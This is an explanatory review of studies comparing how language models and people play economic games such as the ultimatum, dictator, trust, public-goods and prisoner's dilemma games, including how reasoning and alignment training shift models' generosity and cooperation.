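In Wang and colleagues' comparison of four models, every model except DeepSeek-V3 set a lower minimum acceptable offer in the ultimatum game than people did. GPT-4o always gave away $50 as dictator, but as responder it set its minimum at $1 in all 100 runs.

Either choice could come from a person. GPT-4o even passed the Turing test in every role, including that of responder, because the test looks at one role at a time. The trouble is the combination, and a standard model of inequity aversion, the willingness to give up money to avoid having less, or more, than the other player, shows why. Corazzini, Deriu and Guerzoni (2025), in *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models*, use the version by the economists Fehr and Schmidt, in which a player who receives x while the other receives y values the outcome at

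x − α(y − x) if the player has less

x − β(x − y) if the player has more

Here α measures how much a player dislikes being behind, often called envy, and β measures how much they dislike being ahead, or guilt. Estimates for people are typically 0.6 to 1.0 for α and 0.2 to 0.3 for β, so people mind being behind more than being ahead.

GPT-4o's choices imply more aversion to being ahead (β) than to being behind (α), the reverse of the typical human pattern. Accepting $1 when the proposer keeps $99 is worth 1 − 98α, and rejecting is worth zero, so a player who accepts has an α of at most about 0.01. With an α of 0.6, a responder would refuse anything below about $27. Each dollar a dictator gives away costs one dollar and narrows the gap by two, so giving is worthwhile only if β is at least 0.5. GPT-4o gives up $50 to avoid being ahead, but does not give up $1 to avoid being $98 behind. The formula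 is crude, since with a β of 0.3 it predicts that dictators give nothing, whereas most people give something. But no plausible adjustment would make GPT-4o's two choices match the typical human ones.

Corazzini and colleagues found a milder case in Gemma-7B, a small model from Google. It offered 46 to 48% of the pot when the prompt gave the players genders, and as responder it accepted almost any positive offer. They estimate its α (envy) at about 0.45 and its β (guilt) at about 0.54, but neither estimate is very reliable. The pots held only 2 to 10 units and offers had to be whole numbers, so the smallest positive offer was often a large share of the pot. A responder who accepts 1 unit out of 10 has an α of at most 0.125, which suggests that 0.45 is too high. And because they estimated β from ultimatum offers, it may reflect fear of rejection as well as guilt.

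A player who cares about the other's payoff and doesn't mind having less could make both of GPT-4o's choices. Such a player shares generously and never rejects an offer, because rejecting would destroy the other player's money too. Some people may be like this, but in a population made up of them, a selfish proposer could offer $1 every time without being rejected. A simulated sample that reproduces the generous offers but not the rejections therefore leaves out part of what keeps human offers high.

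Models that accept low offers don't always make generous ones. GPT-5 mini offers little and accepts nearly anything, which is self-interested in both roles, while Mistral offers a lot and demands almost half.

Making a model more generous can also make it less willing to accept low offers. Zhang and colleagues studied Llama 3.1 8B with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's internal activity into features that researchers can adjust separately. They found features that differed between the generous and selfish personas, combined them into a single adjustment, and applied it while the model played without a persona. Adjusting the model toward generosity raised its dictator gifts, its ultimatum offers, and the minimum offer it would accept. The same adjustment hardly changed its answers to three arithmetic puzzles, so it wasn't just making every number larger.

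### Predicting what other people give

A researcher can ask a model how people would play instead of asking it to play. In *Assessing Large Language Models' ability to predict how humans balance self-interest* (2024), Capraro, Di Paolo and Pizziol gave GPT-4 the instructions from 108 dictator experiments in 12 countries. For each experiment, they asked it to imagine 1,000 people from that country and estimate how many would make each choice. They also tried Google's Bard and Microsoft's Bing Chat, which often misunderstood the task.

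In the 94 standard dictator games, people gave 30.6% on average and GPT-4 predicted 42.4%. It overestimated giving in 74 of them. For 41 experiments, Capraro and colleagues could compare the full distributions:

| Choice | People | GPT-4's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Give nothing | 34.7% | 22.3% |
| Give half | 25.9% | 15.7% |
| Give everything | 8.5% | 21.6% |

GPT-4 placed the three peaks correctly but got their heights wrong. This was still true when Capraro and colleagues included only papers that were online before 2021, roughly when GPT-4's training data ended, so the error occurred even for studies that could have been in its training data.

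GPT-4 also predicted some effects of changing the rules. When dictators can take money from the recipient as well as give it, fewer people give anything and fewer give half, and GPT-4 predicted both changes. But it predicted an average gift of 17.6%, whereas the people in those experiments took 16.7% on average. In another set of games, dictators could transfer either everything or nothing, and only the verb describing the choice changed. GPT-4 correctly predicted that calling the selfish option "steal" would produce the most altruism, but it predicted that 55% of people would be altruistic, when 29% were. With the verb "boost", it predicted 36.8%, and the actual share was 5%.

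These errors lean toward generosity, as the models' own gifts do, but prediction and play are different tasks. A model playing the game makes one choice and can pick the most acceptable division every time, while a model predicting how people play has to cover the whole distribution, including the people who keep everything. ChatGPT-4 gave half in every dictator game it played, yet GPT-4 predicted that fewer than one person in six would do so. The fixed equal split therefore can't be explained by a lack of information about how much people vary. A developer who needs to know how often people make each choice can avoid the single repeated answer by asking for a forecast, though GPT-4's forecasts included two and a half times as many people who give everything away as there really are.

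## How do language models behave in trust and public-goods games?

Investors in the trust game and contributors to a public good depend on what other players do, unlike players dividing money in the dictator game, who don't have to predict anyone else's behavior. Simulated investors and contributors therefore need human-like expectations of other players as well as human-like generosity. In repeated games, they also have to react to others' past choices as people do.

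### Trust or generosity?

*Can Large Language Model Agents Simulate Human Trust Behavior?* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known early case for simulating investors. This is a different team from the Xie and colleagues who compared chatbots with MobLab players. They had GPT-4 write 53 personas, each with a name, age, job and background, then had several models play as each persona. The models ranged from GPT-4 down to small versions of Llama 2 and Vicuna, all now several generations old. Before choosing how much to send, the model wrote out the persona's beliefs, desires and intentions.

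With $10 to invest in the trust game, GPT-4 sent $6.90 on average, while people in the comparison experiment sent about $6.00. To separate trust from generosity, Xie, Chen and colleagues also used a dictator game in which the experimenter still triples the money but the recipient can't return any. People sent only $3.60 in that game, while GPT-4 sent $6.30. The researchers count this as a match because GPT-4 also sent more when it could get something back, a difference that just reached significance (p = 0.05). But the prospect of a return accounts for 40% of what people sent and only 9% of what GPT-4 sent, so GPT-4's transfers in the trust game mostly reflect generosity rather than trust.

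Another test offered a choice between a certain $5 and a 46% chance of $10. When the outcome depended on a gamble, 29% of people took the chance, compared with 54% when it depended on another person's decision. GPT-4 took the chance 21% and 72% of the time, respectively, so the effect was in the same direction as in people but twice as large. The researchers interpret this as a preference for relying on people rather than luck. In their prompts, however, relying on the other player also gives that player $10 or $20 instead of nothing, so a generous player has a second reason to choose that option.

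In a third test, the investor could choose $10 for each player or trust the other player. Trusting gave both players $15 with probability p, and otherwise left the investor with $8 and the other player with $22. GPT-4 trusted more often as p rose, and its curve was closer to the human one than the other models' were. This is a fairly easy test, since any player who understands the payoffs should respond to p, and trusting earns the investor more on average once p exceeds 2/7. The procedures also differed, because the human participants had stated the lowest probability at which they would trust. Models had trouble with that question, so the researchers asked the models to choose at ten different probabilities.

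Finally, 16 pairs of simulated players played the trust game repeatedly. From 16 human pairs, the researchers had picked out three regularities:

- the trustee usually returns more than the investor sent
- the share returned stays fairly stable from round to round, except in the last round
- the amounts don't fluctuate often

The first two regularities held in 14 of the 16 GPT-4 pairs, and the third held in all 16. GPT-3.5 did worse, with the three holding in 10, 9 and 7 pairs respectively. An investor who always sends $5 and a trustee who always returns $7 would show all three regularities without responding to each other. The prompts also didn't give the number of rounds, so the test couldn't show whether models change their play near the end.

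In tests by Xie, Chen and colleagues, GPT-4 responded to several changes in the rules in the same direction as people, which some smaller models failed to do. But its response was a quarter the size of the human one in one test and double in another. They conclude that GPT-4 is highly aligned with people in how it trusts and in the reasoning behind its choices, which is a broader claim than this evidence supports. Araujo and Uhlig's warning about models' explanations also applies to the written beliefs and intentions.

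### What models expect trustees to return

GPT-4 sent so much even when it could get nothing back that the amount shows little about what it expected from the trustee. Yan, Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games*, measured such expectations more directly in 20 models between November 2025 and January 2026. They sought to measure each model's prior, which is the probability it assigns to each possible return before it has any information about the trustee. They express the return as a ratio r, the share of the tripled money that the trustee sends back.

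Their method, iterated in-context learning, resembles the children's game in which players whisper a message from one to the next. After enough repetitions, the message depends more on what the players expect to hear than on what the first one said. It works as follows:

1. Choose a starting value of r between 0.1 and 0.9.
2. Take investments of $1, $3, $5, $7 and $9, triple each, and simulate a trustee who returns each dollar with probability r.
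3. Show the model the five results and ask what fraction of 100 tokens the next trustee will return.
4. Use the answer as the new r, simulate five new results, and ask again without showing the earlier ones.

Each chain ran for 30 iterations. The researchers ran 30 chains from each of nine starting values, or 270 per model.

Suppose a model combines evidence like a statistician, and its prior has an average of m and counts as much as k observed dollars. The five tripled investments add up to $75. If the trustees returned a share r of that money, the model's best estimate for the next trustee is

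(75r + km) / (75 + k)

With k = 25 and m = 0.4, the estimate moves a quarter of the way from the evidence to the prior. A chain that starts at 0.9 moves on average to 0.78, then to 0.68. After 30 iterations the starting value has almost no influence, and the answers centre on the model's own prior.

The chain recovers the average of the prior more reliably than its spread. Recovering the spread would require the model's answers to be random draws from the values that remain plausible given the prior and the five results. If the model always gives its best estimate instead, the answers vary too little, and in the example above their standard deviation would be only about two thirds of the prior's.

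Yan and colleagues compared the results with a meta-analysis of human trust games by Johnson and Mislin, in which trustees returned 37.2% on average, with a standard deviation of 11.4 percentage points. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 came closest to the human distribution, with a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.130. This measure is zero for identical distributions and grows when a model assigns high probability to returns that are rare among people. Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.2, two of the newer models, predicted lower returns than people make. Qwen2.5 72B and Llama 3.1 70B had priors with two peaks, consistent with two kinds of trustee.

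A meta-analysis usually pools the averages of whole experiments, so the 11.4 points probably measure variation between experiments, which is smaller than the variation between individual trustees. GPT-4.1 may therefore predict the result of a typical trust experiment well without reproducing how much the people in it vary. The prompt encourages this by instructing the model to imagine that it is a behavioural economics researcher predicting a result.

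To test whether these expectations relate to how the model plays, the researchers had GPT-4.1 act as trustee after seeing one earlier exchange, then predicted its returns from three priors. The typical error was 11.9 percentage points with the model's own elicited prior, 12.7 with the human prior, and 16.1 with a flat prior that treats every return as equally likely. The elicited prior helps predict play, but the human prior is almost as good.

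Yan and colleagues then used GPT-4.1 as a stand-in for the public and varied the investor's identity, using examples such as a doctor, an AI, Mahatma Gandhi and Mark Zuckerberg. The expected return ranged from 29.8% to 44.7% and depended much more on how warm the investor seemed than on how competent. No people played against these investors, so this part has no human baseline.

### Conditional cooperation and the human decline

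Many people in public-goods games are conditional cooperators, who contribute more when others contribute more. Experimenters measure this by asking participants what they would contribute for each possible average contribution by the rest of the group. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) reports that conditional cooperators in a 2001 experiment by Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr gave 0.5 to 0.7 tokens more for each one-token increase in the others' average contribution.

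Conditional cooperation can make contributions fall even if nobody becomes more selfish. Suppose everyone contributes 1.2 tokens plus 0.6 times the others' average in the previous round. A group that starts at 10 tokens each then contributes 7.2, 5.5 and 4.5 in the next three rounds, and levels off at 3. Contributions fall because each player gives less than the others gave in the previous round, and the others then respond to that lower amount.

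If the fixed part is 4 tokens instead of 1.2, the same group's contributions stay at 10. Both groups match other people's contributions at a rate of 0.6, but cooperation declines only in the one with the smaller fixed part. A simulated subject with a human matching rate therefore won't necessarily reproduce the human decline.

### Teo's 360 settings

In a working draft, Teo tests how Qwen 2.5, a family of open-weight models Alibaba released in 2024, plays a public-goods game. Four players each receive 20 tokens in each of ten rounds, and every token contributed returns 0.4 tokens to each player. The human baseline is 96 people in St. Gallen, Switzerland, who played the same game in a study by Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter.

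Teo tested every combination of six model sizes (0.5 to 32 billion parameters), five temperatures, base and aligned versions, two levels of numerical precision, and three wordings of the instructions: neutral, cooperative ("teammates") and competitive ("rivals"). For each of the 360 combinations, Teo simulated 24 groups of four players, matching the size of the human sample.

People's contributions fell by 0.91 tokens per round, while the models' average contribution rose slightly at every model size. The table shows the change per round and the distances from the human distribution, averaged over settings and rounds. The last two columns give final-round contributions for aligned models with neutral instructions, first without and then with an option to punish other players.

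| Player | Change per round | Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance | Wasserstein distance (tokens) | Final round, no punishment | Final round, with punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | −0.91 | 0 | 0 | 3.0 | 15.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | +0.24 | 0.41 | 4.8 | 9.8 | 9.5 |
| 1.5B | +0.13 | 0.49 | 5.8 | 13.0 | 10.8 |
| 3B | +0.19 | 0.45 | 5.1 | 11.5 | 9.1 |
| 7B | +0.13 | 0.52 | 6.5 | 15.6 | 13.6 |
| 14B | +0.16 | 0.43 | 4.9 | 12.5 | 10.3 |
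| 32B | +0.15 | 0.40 | 4.5 | 8.0 | 7.5 |

By both distance measures, the largest model is the closest to people, but it is only slightly closer than the smallest, which has about a sixtieth as many parameters. These distances are averages over many settings, including base models and competitive instructions, so the best single setting may be closer. But no setting matched the human decline. The steepest fall was 0.63 tokens per round, and the few settings with any fall used the 3B model with competitive instructions.

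Aligned models contributed more at the start than base models did. A higher temperature made first-round contributions vary more, though mostly around a single typical amount. Numerical precision made no systematic difference.

Teo also measured conditional cooperation by telling the model what the other three players would each contribute, from 0 to 20 tokens, and asking for its own contribution. The 1.5B model added 0.12 to 0.23 tokens for each extra token from the others, depending on the temperature. The 7B model added 0.25 to 0.34. The 32B model added 0.47 to 0.70, almost exactly the human range, but its contributions didn't fall over the ten rounds.

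Teo explains this by describing the models as "static" players that set a level of cooperation to suit the type of game and don't revise it during play. Two further experiments support this explanation. The aligned 32B model contributed 1.8 to 3.3 tokens more when the game had no fixed end and an 80% chance of continuing after each round, so it reacted to the type of game. But adding "This is the final round" left its contribution unchanged at four of the five temperatures, whereas people usually contribute less at the end.

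The model could produce these flat averages even if it responds to other players. A player who contributes 3.2 tokens plus 0.6 times the others' average will settle at 8 tokens in a group of similar players, and the aligned 32B model contributed 8 tokens in the final round. A group made up of copies of one model may have no free riders to pull contributions down. A researcher could test whether the model responds to others by putting it in a group with scripted players who contribute nothing. Whether or not it does, a group of simulated players fails to reproduce the decline in contributions in a human group.

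The difference between models and humans is larger when players can punish each other. After each round, players could pay one token to take three away from another player. In the human experiments, this option raised final-round contributions from 3.0 to 15.2 tokens. The models' contributions fell slightly at every model size. Models of some sizes punished generous contributors more than stingy ones, even in the first round, when they had nothing to retaliate against. The software recorded a punishment of zero whenever it couldn't read an answer, so the models may have punished more than the data show.

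The draft has one author and hasn't been peer reviewed, and it covers one family of models and one sample of people. It also contains small inconsistencies, such as a table whose rows add up to 365 settings instead of 360. Affonso found that larger and newer models stop cooperating in the last round of a finite game, so Qwen 2.5's lack of an end effect may not carry over to them. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) finds free-riding in reasoning models, so steady cooperation isn't a general trait of language models.

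### Other evidence on repeated play

In Bin Tareaf's ten-round game, most models matched the human average at first, but none did by the end. This result supports the main finding with a wider range of models. A researcher who tested only the first round would have accepted most of these models as substitutes for people.

First-round results also vary between studies of the same model. In Wang and colleagues' public-goods game, which recorded only the first round, Qwen2.5 7B contributed less than people, while DeepSeek-V3 contributed more, giving exactly half of its tokens every time. In Teo's game, the aligned 7B model contributed 15.6 of its 20 tokens in the final round, five times as much as people did.

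The peer-reviewed evidence is less clear. In *Simulating Cooperative Prosocial Behavior with Multi-Agent LLMs*, Sreedhar, Cai and colleagues (2025) had copies of GPT-4o mini play public-goods games in a simulated building, where each player walked to another room to tell a moderator its contribution. They mostly tested changes to a single round, and the effects went in the right direction. For example, people contribute about 6 percentage points more when others can see their contributions. The same change raised the simulated players' contributions from about 35% to 60%, an effect roughly four times as large.

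Sreedhar and colleagues ran one test over five rounds, in which two players in each group were told the game was called the "Teamwork Game" and the other two were told it was the "Taxation Game". Average contributions fell from 75% to 55% in the first pair and rose from 30% to 45% in the second. The researchers take this as evidence that the effect of the name fades, as it does for people. Conditional cooperation could produce the same result, since the two pairs played together and the moderator announced the outcome of each round. The average over all four players hardly changed, from 52.5% to 50%, so this test doesn't show the human decline either. But it is hard to compare with the standard game, because it was short and players carried their winnings into the next round.

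A much larger comparison, using a related game, did find a decline. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues, 2026) recreated a human experiment in which hundreds of people played a repeated prisoner's dilemma on one of two networks. One network had 625 positions with four neighbours each, and the other had 604 positions with between 2 and 16 neighbours each. In every round, players chose a single action towards all their neighbours, so the choice resembled a contribution to a small group.

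The nine open-weight models cooperated at very different rates. A Llama 4 model came closest to human play, reproducing the early fall in cooperation and the later levelling off. This contradicts any general claim that language models can't reproduce the decline. But the researchers selected this model because it fitted the human data best, so its success is weak evidence of how a typical model would do.

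The simulated players' individual choices were much less human. On the regular network, people cooperated in 36.8% of rounds on average, with a standard deviation of 17.0 percentage points between individuals. The simulated players averaged 29.1%, with a standard deviation of 6.9 points. After cooperating, their probability of cooperating again typically differed from that of people by 40 points. After defecting, they became less likely to cooperate as more of their neighbours cooperated, the reverse of the human pattern.

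These reactions matter more than the overall curve to anyone collecting examples of cooperation, because each example would record how one player responded to the others. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues found that replacing a fifth of the simulated players with players who chose at random reduced the 40-point error to 26 points. They also considered identical imaginary players who all cooperated at random at the average human rate. In two of the four versions of the experiment, the distribution of individual cooperation rates among these players was closer to the human distribution than the language model's was.

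## Why are some models far more selfish or more cooperative than people?

Qwen 2.5 kept paying into a common account long after people had cut back, while some reasoning models pay in almost nothing. Developers first train their models on broadly similar text, so the most likely cause of such differences is the later training that produces aligned and reasoning models.

### Cooperation with and without reasoning

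An early study pointed to reasoning as an explanation. Kitadai, Rico Lugo and colleagues (2024), in *Can AI with High Reasoning Ability Replicate Human-Like Decision Making*, compared the choices of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in the ultimatum game with 1,000 choices by MobLab players. With plain instructions, GPT-4 almost always offered 50 of 100 coins. The researchers then showed it ten human choices, each with a reason, and had it give its own reason. At most temperatures, its most common offer fell to 40. As responder, it accepted nearly every offer above 20 and refused offers of 10 or less.

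Kitadai and colleagues concluded that better reasoning moves play towards the theoretical solution rather than towards human play. The evidence is thin, because theory predicts an offer near zero and an offer of 40 is about the human average. Kitadai and colleagues also wrote the reasons given in the examples, so GPT-4 may have been imitating their arguments.

*Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) tested this more directly by comparing four pairs of models, one with reasoning and one without, in six one-shot games. In its prisoner's dilemma, each player can keep 100 points or give them to the other, who receives double. In its public-goods game, each of four players keeps or contributes 100 points, and the group shares double the total contributed. The table shows results from 100 trials per game, with each reasoning model below its counterpart.

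| Model | Cooperates in prisoner's dilemma | Contributes to public good | Average dictator gift |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95% | 96% | 50% |
| o1 | 16% | 20% | 42% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 96% | 100% | 47% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 3% | 2% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3% | 23% | 49% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0% | 0% | 28% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100% | 99% | 41% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, extended thinking | 96% | 93% | 32% |

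People cooperate in about 37% of one-shot prisoner's dilemmas, according to a meta-analysis that Affonso cites, and none of these models comes close to that rate. OpenAI's and Google's reasoning models cooperate far less often than people, and their non-reasoning counterparts far more often. In the dictator game, however, reasoning brought every model's average gift closer to the human average of about 28%. A researcher who tested only that game might conclude that reasoning makes models behave more like people.

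Most of these pairs differ in more than reasoning. For instance, o1 and GPT-4o are separate models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet is a single model that can run with or without reasoning, and its cooperation hardly changed between the two. Affonso also found little difference in newer models. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated in 39.3% of rounds with reasoning and 39.8% without, and Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated in 26.5% with reasoning and 28.5% without.

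But reasoning can also make the same model less cooperative. When Li and Shirado had GPT-4o write out its reasoning before choosing in the public-goods game, its cooperation rate fell from 96% to 33% with 15 steps, and most of the drop came by the fifth or sixth step. Asking it to reconsider its first answer cut cooperation by 58%. GPT-4o devised the steps itself, and in one published example the last step was to consider uncertainty and ensure self-interest, although the instructions had set no such goal. Reasoning seems to reduce cooperation when a model treats its own payoff as the problem to solve, and models differ in how readily they do that.

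Li and Shirado suggest that training on human ratings produces the initial generosity. They trace the later selfishness to reasoning techniques first used in programs that play poker, a game in which one player's gain is another's loss. They didn't test either idea, and the one about poker is far-fetched. Developers also train reasoning models on problems with a single correct answer, and most textbooks give "defect" as the correct answer to a one-shot prisoner's dilemma.

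GPT-4o and o1 also played ten rounds of the public-goods game together in groups of four, without being told how long it would last. All-GPT-4o groups kept cooperating, while all-o1 groups cooperated about 20% of the time. In groups with two of each, GPT-4o began at 95% and o1 at 20%, and the group's overall rate settled below 50%, so GPT-4o's cooperation depended partly on the other players. Within mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o, but groups with more copies of o1 earned less overall.

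In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues used a longer game in which players could enforce cooperation. Seven copies of a model each received 20 tokens per round for 15 rounds. They first chose between two groups, only one of which let members pay to reward or punish each other. They then contributed tokens to their group's account, and the software multiplied the total by 1.6 and divided it equally among the group's members.

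People in the original experiment contributed 18.3 tokens on average. The four models without reasoning contributed between 13.7 (GPT-4o) and 18.7 (Llama 3.3 70B). OpenAI's o1-mini contributed 5.4, and the researchers classed 69% of its players as free riders, defined as players who gave 5 tokens or fewer. The larger o1-preview contributed 9.2.

These averages support the paper's title, but the results for o3-mini, another reasoning model, point the other way. It contributed 9.3, 11.1 and 12.6 tokens at low, medium and high reasoning settings, so more reasoning went with more cooperation, though the amounts varied widely at the high setting. The models without reasoning reached their high contributions while handing out far more rewards than punishments, whereas people punished more often than they rewarded. Every model except Llama contributed less than people did, including GPT-4o, which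 cooperates more than people do in a one-shot game.

### Differences between developers and generations

The 25 models in Affonso's study come from seven developers, and they differ much more in cooperation than in strategic skill. Their cooperation rates range from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. The coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) across the models is about 0.5 for cooperation, calculated from the published rates. It is 0.06 for coordination games, in which players gain by matching each other's choices. It is 0.11 for games of strategic depth, which include guessing two thirds of the average guess, a task that requires working out what others will guess.

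Affonso concludes that a model's developer predicts its cooperation better than its size, generation or reasoning ability does. The proposed explanation is that all developers' models learn much the same mathematics and game theory in the first stage of training, which gives them similar strategic skill. Developers then align them using different ratings and methods, which shape how cooperative the models become. Anthropic's four larger models fit this explanation well, with cooperation rates between 69.0% and 71.5%.

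It is less certain which causes matter most. Affonso reports averages and ranges for each developer but not how much of the variance each factor explains. In the published rates, the developer accounts for about 40% of the variance between models, but sorting the 25 models into seven groups at random would account for 25% on average. Dividing them into nine frontier models and 16 mostly cheaper ones accounts for 36%, compared with an average of 4% for a random division. Size, or at least price, may therefore matter about as much as the developer.

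That division has its own problem, because the two groups faced different opponents. The frontier models played only against fixed strategies, such as tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. The cheaper models also played one another. As a result, Claude Opus 4.6's partners had cooperated in the previous round 72% of the time, and Claude Haiku 4.5's only 50%. Both models mostly reciprocated. If Haiku had faced the same moves as Opus and responded as it usually did, it would have cooperated about 51% of the time after the first round instead of 37%, which closes nearly half the gap between them. This estimate is rough, because Opus's partners cooperated more partly in response to its own cooperation.

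Cooperation also changed between generations, so a developer's name is a poor guide to how much its next model will cooperate. Among OpenAI's cheaper models, cooperation fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 38.5% for GPT-4.1 Mini and 6.3% for GPT-5 Mini. Among Google's, it rose from 8.3% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 28.5% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 56.8% for Gemini 3 Flash. Neither trend held for the larger models. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 cooperated in 48.4% of rounds, more than twice as often as GPT-5.3, while Gemini 3.1 Pro dropped to 35.7% from Gemini 3 Pro's 56.2%.

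### One-shot and repeated games

Affonso compares these rates with a human figure of 37%, which puts people near the middle of the range, but that figure comes from one-shot prisoner's dilemmas. The models played ten games, each for at least ten rounds. Only four were prisoner's dilemmas, and the others included three public-goods games and one about diners who split a restaurant bill. Repetition also changes the incentives, because a selfish player may cooperate now to keep a partner cooperating later.

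*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, August 2026) offers a fairer comparison with people's one-shot play, because its nine models also played a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, giving ten answers each. Every model except GPT-4o defected essentially every time, including Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, which cooperated in 57% and 40% of rounds in Affonso's repeated games. Gemini 3 Flash looks more cooperative than people when its repeated play is compared with their one-shot play, but in the one-shot game it is far less cooperative than they are.

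Kundu and colleagues then told the models how similarly the two players make decisions, using a score from 0 to 100%. Six of the nine models always defected at 0% and had switched entirely to cooperation by somewhere between 60% and 80%. If the other player will probably make the same choice, then cooperating probably leads to mutual cooperation, which pays more than mutual defection. The models made this kind of argument in their written reasoning, which focused mostly on their own payoff and rarely mentioned the total for both players. But some models cooperated after being told only that a score existed, so they weren't always calculating carefully.

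Repeated play by recent models looks very different. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (October 2026) found that Claude 4.6 Sonnet, Gemini 3 and GPT 5.2 cooperated 91.2% of the time with partners that followed a generous strategy and 17.7% with partners that followed an extortionate one, designed to take more than an equal share. The partner's expressed emotions had no overall effect. The study classes all three as reasoning models, whereas Affonso lists Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the Gemini 3 models as having no thinking mode. This disagreement casts further doubt on Affonso's finding that reasoning ability matters less than the developer.

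Together, these two studies suggest that recent models defect against a stranger they will meet only once but cooperate with a partner who cooperates in return. A single cooperation rate doesn't show this difference, because the rate depends on how often the researcher's opponents cooperate.

### Base and aligned models as predictors of human choices

These comparisons include no base models, so they can't isolate the effect of alignment. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) compares 120 base models with aligned versions from the same developers, but it tests how well the models predict people's choices, not how the models themselves play.

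For each human decision, Shapira and colleagues gave the model the rules and the history so far, stopped just before the choice, and recorded the probabilities of the possible answers, such as "accept" and "reject". They correlated these probabilities with what people chose. The model in each pair with the higher correlation won, and they dropped pairs that predicted too poorly to compare. The multi-round games contained 10,050 human decisions. For comparison, they added one-shot games between two players with two options each, and choices between lotteries.

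| Human choices | Base model wins | Aligned model wins |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-round bargaining | 75 | 4 |
| Multi-round persuasion | 32 | 4 |
| Multi-round price negotiation | 25 | 1 |
| Repeated prisoner's dilemma and battle of the sexes | 81 | 13 |
| One-shot games | 14 | 57 |
| Lotteries | 28 | 62 |

Base models won 213 of the 235 multi-round comparisons, but aligned models won most of the single-round ones. The same reversal appears within bargaining, where aligned models won 61 to 32 in the first round, before there was any history, and lost 82 to 4 from the second round on. This makes it unlikely that alignment simply damages a model, since a damaged model should do worse everywhere. The prompt format doesn't explain the result either, because base models still won about five times as often when both versions received identical text.

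Base models' advantage over aligned models in predicting people was larger in bargaining than in the repeated prisoner's dilemma and battle of the sexes. In bargaining, the median difference in correlation was 0.22 for models with fewer than 3 billion parameters and 0.36 for those with at least 14 billion. In the other two games, it ranged from 0.04 to 0.11. The prisoner's dilemma is the closest of these to the games researchers use to measure cooperation, and there base models predicted people better in most pairs, but usually not by much.

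Correlation also doesn't measure the overall level of cooperation. A model that overestimated people's cooperation by 30 percentage points in every situation could still have a perfect correlation, so the result doesn't show that base models reproduce how often people cooperate. The human participants in the multi-round games also played against language models, mostly without knowing it. All the tested models were open-weight.

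Shapira and colleagues explain the pattern with a known result about training on ratings. In the usual method, the developer raises the model's expected score from the reward model while penalising it for moving away from the base model. The best possible outcome of that training is

aligned probability ∝ base probability × exp(r / β)

where r is the score an answer receives and β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose a base model gives cooperation a 40% chance, and raters' preferences lead the reward model to score cooperation one point above defection. With β = 0.5, training multiplies the odds of cooperation by e², or about 7.4, and its probability rises to 83%. With β = 0.25, it rises to 97%. A modest preference among raters can thus produce a model that almost always cooperates, even if the base model's 40% was close to the human rate. Using that model's choices to train another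 reward model would feed the raters' preference back in.

In this explanation, aligned models predict well where people do what raters approve of and badly where people bluff, retaliate or hold grudges, which takes several rounds. But for one-shot games, Shapira and colleagues compared the models' predictions with a different standard, the Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing only their own choice. The average correlation was 0.41 for aligned models and 0.28 for base models. In the prisoner's dilemma, the Nash equilibrium is for both players to defect, which a rater who values fairness would be unlikely to recommend. "Normative" here therefore covers both what game theory recommends and what people consider moral.

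### Textbook answers or approved answers?

A model that gives the game theorist's answer will be more selfish than most people, while one that gives the moralist's answer will be more generous. Teo (2026), in *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines*, defends a version of the first account. It treats a human choice as

human choice = textbook solution + δ

where δ is the correction that behavioural economists add for things such as fairness or the influence of other players. Teo attributes δ to people's limited ability to carry out the full calculation. A language model can instead recall a worked solution from its training text, so its δ should be close to zero in well-known games. In unfamiliar games it would have a δ of its own, with a different pattern from the human one.

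The argument is purely theoretical, and several known results count against it. The textbook solution to a one-shot prisoner's dilemma is never to cooperate, but Teo's own table of earlier studies includes one in which GPT-3.5 cooperated 65% of the time, compared with 37% for people. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet were even further from the textbook solution in Li and Shirado's experiment. They almost always cooperated, which is the choice raters would be likely to approve of.

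The reasoning models fit the textbook better, but only in some games. DeepSeek-R1 never cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma or the public-goods game, but as dictator it gave away 28% of its points, when the textbook prediction is zero. Li and Shirado also let each model pay to punish a player who had taken points from someone else. A selfish player wouldn't pay, because punishment brings no benefit in a one-shot game, but R1 paid in all 100 trials and o1 in 59. DeepSeek-V3, without reasoning, gave away half its points as dictator but defected in 97% of prisoner's dilemmas. A single model can evidently follow the textbook in one game and convention in another. "Defect" may be so well known as the solution to the prisoner's dilemma that it outweighs any other influence on the models' choices in that game.

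Teo also predicts that a model's choices in repeated games won't depend on earlier moves the way people's do. But Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 92.8% of the time after its partner cooperated and 4.5% of the time after its partner defected. Teo already allows the baseline to be whichever classical solution suits the game, so the account would become very hard to refute if a defender could also count any well-known strategy, such as tit-for-tat, because it is in the textbooks.

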